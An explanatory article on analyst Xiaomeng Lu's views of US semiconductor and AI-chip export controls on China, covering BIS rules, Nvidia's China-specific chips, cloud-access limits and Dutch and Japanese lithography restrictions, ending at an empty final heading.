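# Xiaomeng Lu on US semiconductor and AI export controls against China

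## Xiaomeng Lu and the US chip controls

Xiaomeng Lu is a director in the geo-technology practice of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. She comments in interviews and the press on the export controls that the United States uses to restrict China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. These controls forbid the sale of certain goods, software or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Its central rule on chips for China dates from 7 October 2022, and the US government has since tightened and loosened the controls.

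Lu was already a director at Eurasia Group in October 2021, when she appeared on the Two Think Minimum podcast episode *Xiaomeng Lu on China's Tech Crackdown* (2021). According to her Eurasia Group biography, she previously led the China practice at the consulting firm Access Partnership, where she helped large US financial and cloud companies enter the Chinese market. Before that, she was a global policy director at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body for technology firms, where she campaigned against regulations that would have cost electronics manufacturers billions. Her past and present employers serve companies that the chip rules affect. Eurasia Group also owns GZERO Media, the news outlet that carried several of the remarks discussed below. These ties may help explain why she so often mentions compliance costs and lost sales, but they are no reason to dismiss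 what she says.

### Why chips, and who makes them

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model processes huge amounts of text or images. Nearly all of this work is simple arithmetic that can be done in parallel. AI developers mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few operations at a time very quickly. Developers link tens of thousands of these chips together for weeks or months, so the speed at which chips exchange data matters as well as the speed of each chip. Older chips can do the same calculations, but developers need more of them, and more electricity and time.

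The US company Nvidia designs most of these chips but owns no factory that could make them, so it relies chiefly on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. In GZERO Media's *Will a “silicon shield” help protect Taiwan?*, an interview that followed US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island in August 2022, Lu said TSMC made more than 90% of the world's smallest and most advanced chips. "Smallest" refers to the process node, a label in nanometres for each generation of manufacturing. A smaller number means a newer generation, which packs more circuitry into the same area and uses less power per calculation.

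TSMC in turn depends on machines from abroad. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. American and Japanese firms build much of the other equipment, and Japan supplies specialised chemicals. American firms also dominate the software for designing chips. The United States makes few of the most advanced chips itself, but hardly any factory can make them without American technology, and BIS based its rule on that dependence.

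### How the October 2022 rule works

Asia Times' *US chipping away at semiconductor supply chains* summarized the rule as a combination of controls on software, people, knowledge transfers, equipment and US components in foreign products. Each control closes a way around the others.

BIS required a licence to export to China any chip above set levels of computing speed and data exchange with other chips. It also required one for a much wider range of goods if the seller knew they would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. For most applications it adopted a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse a licence unless the applicant gave them a reason to grant it.

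A ban on finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could soon make their own, so BIS controlled equipment too. Some machines needed a licence for export to China regardless of the buyer. Sellers also needed a licence for any other item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary spare part, if they knew it was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. "Advanced" meant processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre node or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, and storage memory with 128 layers or more. BIS applied the presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories and judged foreign-owned ones case by case. That distinction mattered to South Korea's Samsung, which by Lu's account had invested over $20 billion in its operations in one Chinese city.

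The rule also required "US persons" (US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone physically in the country) to get a licence to support production at those factories, even if nothing they supplied was American. An American engineer who maintained machines at an advanced Chinese plant, for example, had to stop or apply for a licence.

The broadest part of the rule covered goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. For example, if a Chinese company designs a chip above the threshold and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver it because its factory runs on American machines. This applies even though no American firm is party to the sale and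 the chip travels from Taiwan to China. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in the Harvard National Security Journal, likened the whole package to an "economic bomb" and stressed its worldwide reach.

Unlike these controls, which depend on the product or its use, the much older Entity List depends on the buyer. BIS can add a foreign organisation if officials have reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that it acts against US national security or foreign policy. Sellers then need a licence to supply it, usually even with goods that anyone else could buy freely. For some entries BIS adds a marking called Footnote 4, which extends the requirement to foreign-made goods. In October 2022 it gave that marking to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. A year later, as Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) recorded, it listed the Chinese AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads with their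 subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the same terms. Biren could still design chips, but foreign factories using American tools now needed a licence to make them for it.

Lu discussed the list on 10 October 2023 in Technology Policy Institute's *Unpacking US-China Tech Policies with Xiaomeng Lu on Two Think Minimum* (2023), her fullest published interview on the subject. She passed on a complaint from a senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy that Washington had been listing about one Chinese company a day, with no criteria a company could meet to get off. Lu offered no count of her own. Asked whether there really was no way off, she agreed: "There's no due process at all." This overstates the law, because a listed organisation can petition BIS in writing, and a committee drawn from several departments then decides. The procedure does favour keeping organisations on the list, since the committee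 adds them by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, and BIS publishes no checklist for removal. The diplomat therefore had a point about the missing criteria.

### Huawei and Chinese self-reliance

The best-known entry on the list is Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, which BIS added in May 2019. In *Who's winning the war over chips?*, an interview with Moran for GZERO Media, Lu traced the contest over chips to the sanctions on Huawei. She said that before 2017 and 2018 Beijing had thought of China as a great digital power, home to some of the world's biggest platform companies. The sanctions then "kneecapped" Huawei's business in 5G mobile networks, and Chinese leaders saw that they relied on a handful of chip suppliers, some of them American, and had almost no way to retaliate in the near term. Lu said this led to the slogan of "technology self-reliance",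 which sharpened the sense of competition in Washington and drew more attention to Taiwan.

Her chronology combines two steps. After the 2019 listing, Huawei could still buy many chips made outside the United States, including TSMC's. BIS closed that route in May and August 2020 by extending its authority to foreign-made chips for Huawei, an early version of the method it used against a whole country in 2022.

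Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before 2019. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* says Chinese leaders recognized advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago. In October 2023, Lu herself traced Chinese industrial policy for semiconductors back to 2014, with about $50 billion pledged in the first wave and an estimated $40 billion in the next. The 2019 sanctions therefore cannot have started the policy, which was already five years old. But they may well have made it more urgent and given companies such as Huawei, which had been content to buy the best foreign chips, their own reason to want Chinese ones. *The Geopolitics of Semiconductors*, published in 2020 by Lu's employer, Eurasia Group, made a similar point, predicting that stricter controls would be "further spurring" China's efforts to build a separate system.

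### The Sullivan speech

Lu sees a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as the turning point on the American side. She called it a "watershed moment" and placed it in October 2022, but Sullivan gave it on 16 September, three weeks before the rule. In it he set out the thinking that BIS then turned into law.

Sullivan said that the United States had until then followed a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For advanced chips, he said, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). Lu's paraphrase blurs the change a little because she has Sullivan calling for a lead of "multiple generations", which sounds much like the policy he was abandoning. As a hypothetical example, if chip performance doubles with each two-year generation and China may buy whatever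 is two generations old, China always has access to a quarter of the best performance available. If Washington instead freezes the limit at today's level, China's share falls from a quarter to one thirty-second within six years, even though the limit has not been tightened.

To explain the timing of Sullivan's speech, Lu pointed to a feeling in Washington that the United States was falling behind, and to the tension that followed Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which she said many observers regarded as one of the triggers. She had been "somewhat surprised" at the time. During the Trump years people had argued over whether US policy amounted to containing China, and she thought the speech gave a more definite answer.

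Others saw less of a break. The Wire China's *Everything We're Competing On* (2022) presented the October rule as the culmination of seven years of policy that began in the last days of the Obama administration. The two views are compatible, because Sullivan changed the goal of the controls but used instruments that were in place by 2022 and that BIS had already used against Huawei.

Lu leaned towards seeing continuity between Trump and Biden. In October 2023 she said that Chinese observers had hoped Biden would be very different from Trump, but realised after a year or so that the difference was "in style, not in substance". If anything, Biden put more weight on competition. That was a fair judgement of Trump's first term, but it does not apply to his second. In July 2025, after its chief executive met Trump, Nvidia announced that it would again apply to sell its restricted H20 chip to China.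 Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* called the turn "a reverse paradigm shift". In December the administration said that it would allow the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, described as the most powerful AI chip that Washington had ever approved for China. BIS wrote the decision into its rules on 13 January 2026 and dropped the presumption of denial for such chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

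In 2023, Lu worried that US-China relations would worsen if Trump returned to office. On chip sales, at least, US policy moved closer to what China wanted. That may not last. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described US controls as standing between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, with a middle course more likely than either.

### What the controls were for

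Lu thought that Sullivan's speech pointed towards containing China, but then qualified the word: "maybe in more practical sense, slowing them down, blocking some access". Bradford and colleagues report that Biden administration officials meant to cut China off from the chips behind its military modernisation, its surveillance systems and its broader economy. Sullivan described the aim more narrowly in April 2023, when he insisted that the measures were "tailored" and were not a technology blockade.

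Lu doubted the military argument for the controls. She said fighter jets and smart missiles mostly run on chips many generations old, which is one reason Russia and Iran can still find parts for their weapons on open or grey markets. She conceded that nobody outside government knows what the most advanced US systems contain. But her objection misses part of the official case, which was more about using data centres to design weapons, sort intelligence and plan operations than about the chips inside missiles. Her view of the controls' practical effect is more convincing. The same GPU can train a model for an army or a shopping site, so blocking its export slows both, whatever the officials intended.

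### Her statements and their dates

Lu's views on the controls are known from a few interviews and quotations over several years in which the rules kept changing, so the date of each one matters. The interview with Moran is undated, but it appears between items of 2 and 4 December 2022 in GZERO Media's running list of articles, about eight weeks after the October rule. When Lu called the new controls "quite effective" in the near term in that interview, they had barely begun to take effect, and she was thinking mainly of Chinese supercomputers.

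Lu gave the long interview on 10 October 2023, one week before BIS revised the rule. She knew a revision was close. She also thought the administration had slowed the pace of new measures and might be holding some back, including limits on cloud services, to avoid spoiling a meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping planned for November. BIS still published the revision on 17 October, and Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023) treated it as a substantial tightening. In November 2023, when Nvidia was again looking for chips it could lawfully sell to China, Lu told GZERO Media that the company's behaviour had become "very annoying" to the US government.

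The outgoing Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. In GZERO Media (2025), published the following day, Lu objected that data centres in more than 100 countries would have to go through "an onerous process" for licences, even if US cloud companies owned them. She expected the rule to discourage many countries from buying American and to weaken US firms against Chinese competitors. She added that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had shown that a developer could build a good model with less advanced chips.

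Eurasia Group's list of her press appearances since then includes a New York Times article of 16 October 2025 on China's restrictions on rare earths and a CNBC article of 23 September 2026 on Chinese AI chips. The CNBC headline presents the quotation "You can't choke us off" as China's message to Trump, and this is not evidence of Lu's own opinion.

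## Nvidia's chips for China and remote access to computing power

Under the October 2022 rule, an AI chip needed a licence for China only if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia designed its next products for China so that they reached only one of these limits, which led to the dispute that Lu commented on in November 2023.

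### The chip thresholds

The performance score combines speed with precision. Chips can calculate with shorter or longer numbers, and longer ones take more work, so BIS multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the length of the numbers in bits. The October 2023 rule on chips, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), names this score total processing performance and gives the formula:

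total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to the company's specifications. That gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. Its links to other chips carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions and needed a licence. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which performed as many operations a second but had links of only 400 gigabytes a second. Its score was still too high, but its links were now slow enough for Nvidia to sell it without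 a licence. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100, with its links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

Slower links delay training only when chips have to wait for each other's results, and engineers can schedule much of the exchange while the chips are still calculating. Within a year of setting the 2022 limits, BIS concluded that some chips they didn't cover were nearly as useful for training AI models as those they did. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

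BIS therefore dropped the interconnect condition in October 2023. A score of 4,800 alone was now enough to require a licence, which ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800. To stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones, it also introduced performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. If a manufacturer cut an A100 into three equal chips, each would score only 1,664. But each would still need a licence, because its area would shrink with its score and its density would stay at 6.04.

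BIS created a middle band for data-centre chips below this level. It covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping such a chip to China, and BIS had 25 days to object.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Links (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
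|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | No licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the 2023 limits. This time it kept the fast links and cut most of the computing speed. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368 (148 × 16), 32 points below the middle band. A chip can also fall into that band with a score as low as 1,600, but only if its density is at least 3.2. The H20's density is only 2.9 because it uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the computing circuitry switched off.

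Neither version of the test measured how fast a chip reads its own memory. That speed matters most when people use a finished model, because the chip rereads the model's numbers for every new word or part of a word. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second and the H100 reads 3.35. The H20 could read through a 40-gigabyte model about 100 times a second and the H100 about 84 times, even though the H100 calculates more than six times as fast. In 2025, twenty former national security officials and experts wrote to the Commerce Department that the H20 was better than the H100 at running models. Their letter, quoted in The Decoder, called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities".

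### "Who will win this game?"

The Financial Times reported that Nvidia was developing three new chips for China to comply with the October 2023 rule. Shortly afterwards, in GZERO Media's *Enter the chip wars*, Lu said that officials found the company "very annoying" because it still seemed interested in "sneaking around" rules they had already had to revise. She expected "a tussle" between the regulator and the commercial champion, and wondered who would win.

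Nvidia's defence was that it obeyed the law. When it released the A800, it said the chip met the US government's test and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. After the 2023 rule also stopped sales of its best gaming chip to China, Nvidia released a weaker version and said it had "extensively engaged with the U.S. government" during development, as Fortune (2024) reported. The calculations above support Nvidia on the law, since the published limits did not cover the A800, and the company sold the chip openly. "Sneaking" is therefore a harsh word, though Lu was describing the mood among officials and did not accuse the company of a violation.

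Jim Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, blamed the design of the rules. In the same article, he said that only an embargo on all chips would stop the sales, "instead of fussing around with export thresholds". He also thought the administration was stuck, because retaliating against Nvidia could damage the American lead in chips. In Henshall (2023), *What to Know About the U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security viewed the revisions more favorably, as a sign that the administration meant to adapt as the industry responded.

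Lewis was right that any threshold permits chips just below it, and that Nvidia had a strong incentive to build them. But an embargo would have stopped only open sales. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, about 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China by late 2023, and Chinese organisations were also renting such chips through the cloud.

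### From the H20 to the H200

For the next year and a half Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped the sales without changing the thresholds. It told Nvidia that H20 exports broke the separate limits on chips for Chinese supercomputers. *The H20 Problem*, a paper by the think tank Institute for Progress, had just argued the same and urged BIS to send Nvidia an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular product. A chip below the thresholds could therefore still need a licence because of its likely use, which weakens the argument that staying below them was enough.

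The ban lasted three months. The administration changed course in July and then agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the sales revenue. Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw the deal as a one-off result of the trade talks with China. Jake Sullivan, whose 2022 speech Lu had called a watershed, objected in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation".

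Nvidia had won the lifting of the H20 ban, but its Chinese customers later came under pressure from their own government. Beijing's first response was muted. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* recounts that a foreign ministry spokesman merely repeated the usual objections to politicising trade and technology. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China, according to a Financial Times report cited by Export Compliance Daily (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was disappointed.

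Dan Kim, a former Commerce Department official, was unsure how serious the ban was. He told Export Compliance Daily that Chinese leaders were "in a dilemma" because they wanted the best chips for AI but did not want to depend on American ones. Rhodium Group had written in July that Washington's plan to keep China dependent on American technology conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

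In her comment of November 2023, Lu described a regulator that wanted to stop sales and a company that wanted to make them. She left Beijing out and took Chinese demand for granted, which was reasonable at the time because Chinese companies were ordering all the Nvidia chips they could get. Chinese state media were still only commenting on the affair. Reuters' *U.S. in game of "catch me if you can" with Nvidia* (2023) reported that the Global Times had called it a game of "catch me if you can" and predicted that it would speed up Chinese innovation. Lu knew about the self-reliance policy, which she had discussed at length a month earlier, but she did not connect it with Nvidia's sales.

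The H200, which Trump approved for China in December 2025, scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's score and more than three times the licence threshold. It still needs a licence, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed only how officials judge the application. They now decide case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and reads its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The memory limit partly corrects the omission that the H20 had exposed, but it is well above the H200's 4,800 gigabytes a second.

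The conditions require the exporter to certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips. It may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users in China and several other countries.

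In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that Washington had approved small quantities of the H200 for China, but that the company had not yet earned anything from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. By then a sale needed the consent of both governments, so Nvidia could no longer settle the contest Lu had described by winning in Washington alone. Lu does not discuss the H20 or the H200 in any of her known interviews or press quotations.

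### Remote access

All these rules apply when someone ships a chip abroad or passes it on to a new owner or use. But a company in China that rents computing power can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there and download the result without the hardware ever entering China. For training a model, renting chips on a long-term contract can be nearly as good as owning them. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* described how iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that was on the Entity List, rented restricted chips this way.

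The October 2023 rule fits Lu's guess that the administration was holding back limits on cloud services. BIS cited credible reports in the rule that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, but it did not restrict the practice and only asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible rules. In November 2023, Lu was still watching for a ban on cloud access to GPUs, which did not come until November 2026. She had suspected that the Biden–Xi meeting was the reason for the delay, but it can explain at most the first few weeks.

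In 2023, BIS acted against a related practice, in which a Chinese company buys chips through a subsidiary in another country. It required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. But in May 2025 the administration announced that it would not enforce the later AI diffusion rule, which caused confusion about what still applied. Reuters later reported that Chinese AI companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia might have acquired Nvidia's newest chips without licences. BIS responded with guidance on 31 May 2026, and a spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had been in place since 2023. In the guidance, BIS (2026) also assured legitimate data-centre operators that they did not have to stop ongoing operations.

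That assurance lasted less than six months. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or passes on advanced AI chips anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance of more than 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a large training run.

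The licensing duty applies to those who supply or hold the chips, not to the Chinese customer. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing work among sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share their workload over a network. It also applies when an operator repurposes chips it already has. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future exports.

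A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, which partly addresses Lu's objection that the diffusion rule burdened even American-owned data centres. She has made no known comment on the new rule.

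A scandal at Nvidia explains the rule's timing better than the rapid advances in cloud computing that BIS (2026) cited to justify it, since companies had been renting chips in this way for years. Shortly before the rule came out, Huang lost his post as chief executive over an affair in which data centres in Southeast Asia were central, as Emont, Woo and colleagues (2026) reported in *L'azzardo cinese di Jensen Huang*. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) described a growing debate over whether Washington was doing enough to keep advanced chips from China. One company in the affair, Singapore's Megaspeed, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips for data centres in the region. US officials had been investigating since at least 2025 whether it helped Chinese customers get around the controls.

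The rule's authorship also suggests that the White House was in a hurry. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau (*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

By early December Huang was back at the head of Nvidia. On 3 December he testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators asked him how Nvidia's chips had reached China and in what numbers (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be around a million chips.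 The limit on remote access does not affect chips already in China. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it had not become law by early December 2026.

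## Chipmaking machines and the agreements with the Netherlands and Japan

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips can design its own, but it still needs a factory to make them. The US needs help from the Netherlands and Japan to keep such factories from getting lithography machines, which print the circuits.

### What lithography machines do

A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive film covering the wafer. Other machines then develop the film, etch the pattern into the material underneath and deposit new material. The fineness of the pattern depends on the light and the optics:

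smallest line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on how well the factory runs the process, but for evenly spaced lines it cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. In one exposure, these "immersion" machines can print lines no narrower than 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nanometres.

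EUV light is hard to work with because air and glass absorb it, so the machine needs a vacuum inside and mirrors instead of lenses. It produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. ASML has no competitor in EUV, but in immersion DUV it competes with Japan's Nikon, which sells far fewer machines. Dutch and Japanese firms together had more than 99% of the world market for machines that project circuit patterns in 2019, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. Another Japanese firm, Tokyo Electron, leads in machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film and develop it, and also makes etching and deposition tools.

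Lu called lithography one of the bigger hurdles for China. She said that taking an old iPhone apart does not teach anyone to make its chips. She described machines that fill several buses, cost hundreds of millions of dollars each and have to be assembled in the customer's factory. That description fits EUV machines, since an immersion DUV machine costs tens of millions.

### From the EUV licence to the rules of 2023

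CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* recounts how the United States persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel a licence for sending an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Lu correctly said that ASML never sold an EUV machine to China, because US officials intervened after a sale had begun.

In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China without waiting for the Netherlands and Japan to join. It could do so because American firms dominate the equipment market for several chipmaking steps, including deposition and etching. Acting alone was risky because Dutch and Japanese firms might have developed replacements for the American machines and had the Chinese market to themselves. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese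 help. The US government therefore wanted both countries to promise not to supply replacements and to stop selling China their own advanced lithography machines.

The Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States in late January 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking machines to China. The governments published no text, and some officials preferred the word "understanding" to "deal". Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023 and required licences for 23 types of equipment. The Dutch rule followed on 1 September and covered the more advanced immersion DUV machines. ASML already held licences to ship some of these until the end of the year, so Lu gave 1 January 2024 as the date when shipments would stop.

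The published transcript of her interview quotes Lu as saying that the October 2022 rule cut off ASML's supply of the "higher end EUV machine" to China. She must have meant DUV, since China had been unable to get EUV machines since 2019. Even with that correction, the statement overstates the rule's effect. The US rule stopped Americans from supporting advanced Chinese factories, but ASML could still ship DUV machines from the Netherlands until the Dutch rule took effect.

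Washington and The Hague later tightened the controls. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over some older immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024 and added measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025.

### Concessions to allies

Lu said that the United States had won over the Japanese, Dutch and South Koreans partly by making concessions, and gave South Korea as an example. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and without American equipment they could not have kept those plants up to date. BIS gave them one-year authorisations soon after the October 2022 rule. On 9 October 2023, the day before Lu's interview, the South Korean government announced that the two companies could keep importing equipment indefinitely without separate licences.

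Lu paraphrased Washington's message as "We don't want to kill your factory overnight", followed by a suggestion to wind the plants down slowly. The exemption fits the first part but not the second, because it had no end date. In February 2023 a US official had talked about capping the level of technology in these plants, which would have been closer to what she described. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the exemption at the end of the year. It then approved equipment for 2026 only, so the plants now need Washington's approval each year.

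The arrangements with the Netherlands and Japan support Lu's general point better than her own example, the Korean exemption. That exemption gave the two countries nothing, so it cannot explain why they joined. They did get secrecy, which they wanted because they feared Chinese retaliation, and they wrote their own rules. Their companies could also keep servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories after American firms had to stop. When BIS extended its authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries.

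She said little about Japan beyond its place in the supply chain and in these talks. GZERO Media interviewed her colleague Nick Reiners about the Japanese and Dutch decision.

### Stockpiling

Lu was sure that Chinese companies were using the months before January 2024 to buy as many machines as they could. She put their reasoning as "Let's hoard as many as we can before the restriction kicks in." ASML's annual reports show a steep rise in sales to China:

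| Year | Sales to China | Share of ASML's total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |

China's share of ASML's machine sales, excluding servicing, rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. The timing fits Lu's account of hoarding, but that was not the only cause. ASML said it had previously filled less than half of its Chinese orders and caught up when customers elsewhere postponed theirs.

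Sales to Chinese companies rose by about 40% in 2024, after the deadline had passed, so a rush to beat it cannot explain that year's sales either. By then ASML could no longer freely ship its more advanced immersion machines, so Chinese buyers bought older models that were still legal. Some of these purchases were for the ordinary expansion of factories that make older chips. But buyers also expected further controls, and CSIS considers buying ahead of them the most likely explanation for the boom. It cites remarks in July 2024 by the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Many of the machines had probably not been installed yet.

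The same study found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are partly estimated. The companies also shipped more from factories abroad. Their sales to China were 1.1 times the value of US exports of such equipment to China in 2016 and 3.1 times that value in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that covered only shipments from the United States.

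ASML's dependence on China has since declined. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 27%, while Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* puts it at 33%, which appears to be the share of machine sales alone. The company told investors to expect about 20% for 2026.

### The Huawei Mate 60

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro in late August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. The research firm TechInsights took one apart and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. BIS had meant to keep Chinese factories from making chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, and SMIC had no EUV machine.

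SMIC made 7-nanometre chips by patterning the same layer more than once with DUV machines. Despite the label, the finest wiring in a 7-nanometre chip is typically about 20 nanometres wide. That is too narrow for a single DUV exposure, but a factory can print two coarser patterns and interleave them. The extra steps take time and can introduce more defects. For example, if a process needed 30 extra steps and each ruined 1% of the chips, only about 74% would still be usable.

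Lu said the Chinese had taken outdated tools, probably DUV, and pushed them to the limit. TSMC had already used DUV machines to make its own first 7-nanometre chips in 2018. US policy also left SMIC the means to do the same. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it barred the company from equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below. Immersion DUV machines did not meet that description because factories also use them for older chips.

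Six weeks after the launch, Lu credited Huawei with "a little bit technical progress" but said "the jury is still out" on whether US policy had failed. She cited Raimondo's testimony to Congress that the government had no evidence of large-scale production. By Lu's figures, Huawei had sold about a million of the phones, while Apple typically sold three million phones a month in China. She doubted that Huawei could take much of the market if it needed three or six months to produce each million. She said Apple's newest chips were several generations ahead, though people who only sent emails and messages might hardly notice.

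Her doubt about volume was reasonable at the time but did not hold up for long. The market research firm Canalys estimated that Huawei shipped about 46 million phones in China in 2024, compared with Apple's 43 million. Not all of Huawei's phones contained 7-nanometre chips, but the company had clearly taken market share, which was the test Lu had set.

SMIC does not publish its yield, the proportion of chips that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC's yield on advanced chips was less than a third of TSMC's and its prices were 40% to 50% higher. A year later, the newspaper reported that the yield of Huawei's newest AI chips had doubled in a year to close to 40%. Phone processors should have a higher yield because they are much smaller, so each one is less likely to contain a defect. State support also lets SMIC keep producing at yields that would be unprofitable for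 an ordinary business. The controls made these chips expensive but did not prevent their production in large numbers.

Lu's view of the technological gap was better supported. SMIC's 7-nanometre phone chip appeared five years after TSMC's. In December 2025, TechInsights found that the chip in Huawei's latest phone was made with a newer SMIC process, roughly comparable to 5 nanometres but less dense than the versions TSMC and Samsung had introduced in 2020. By that measure, China was still about five years behind.

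### Could China build its own machines?

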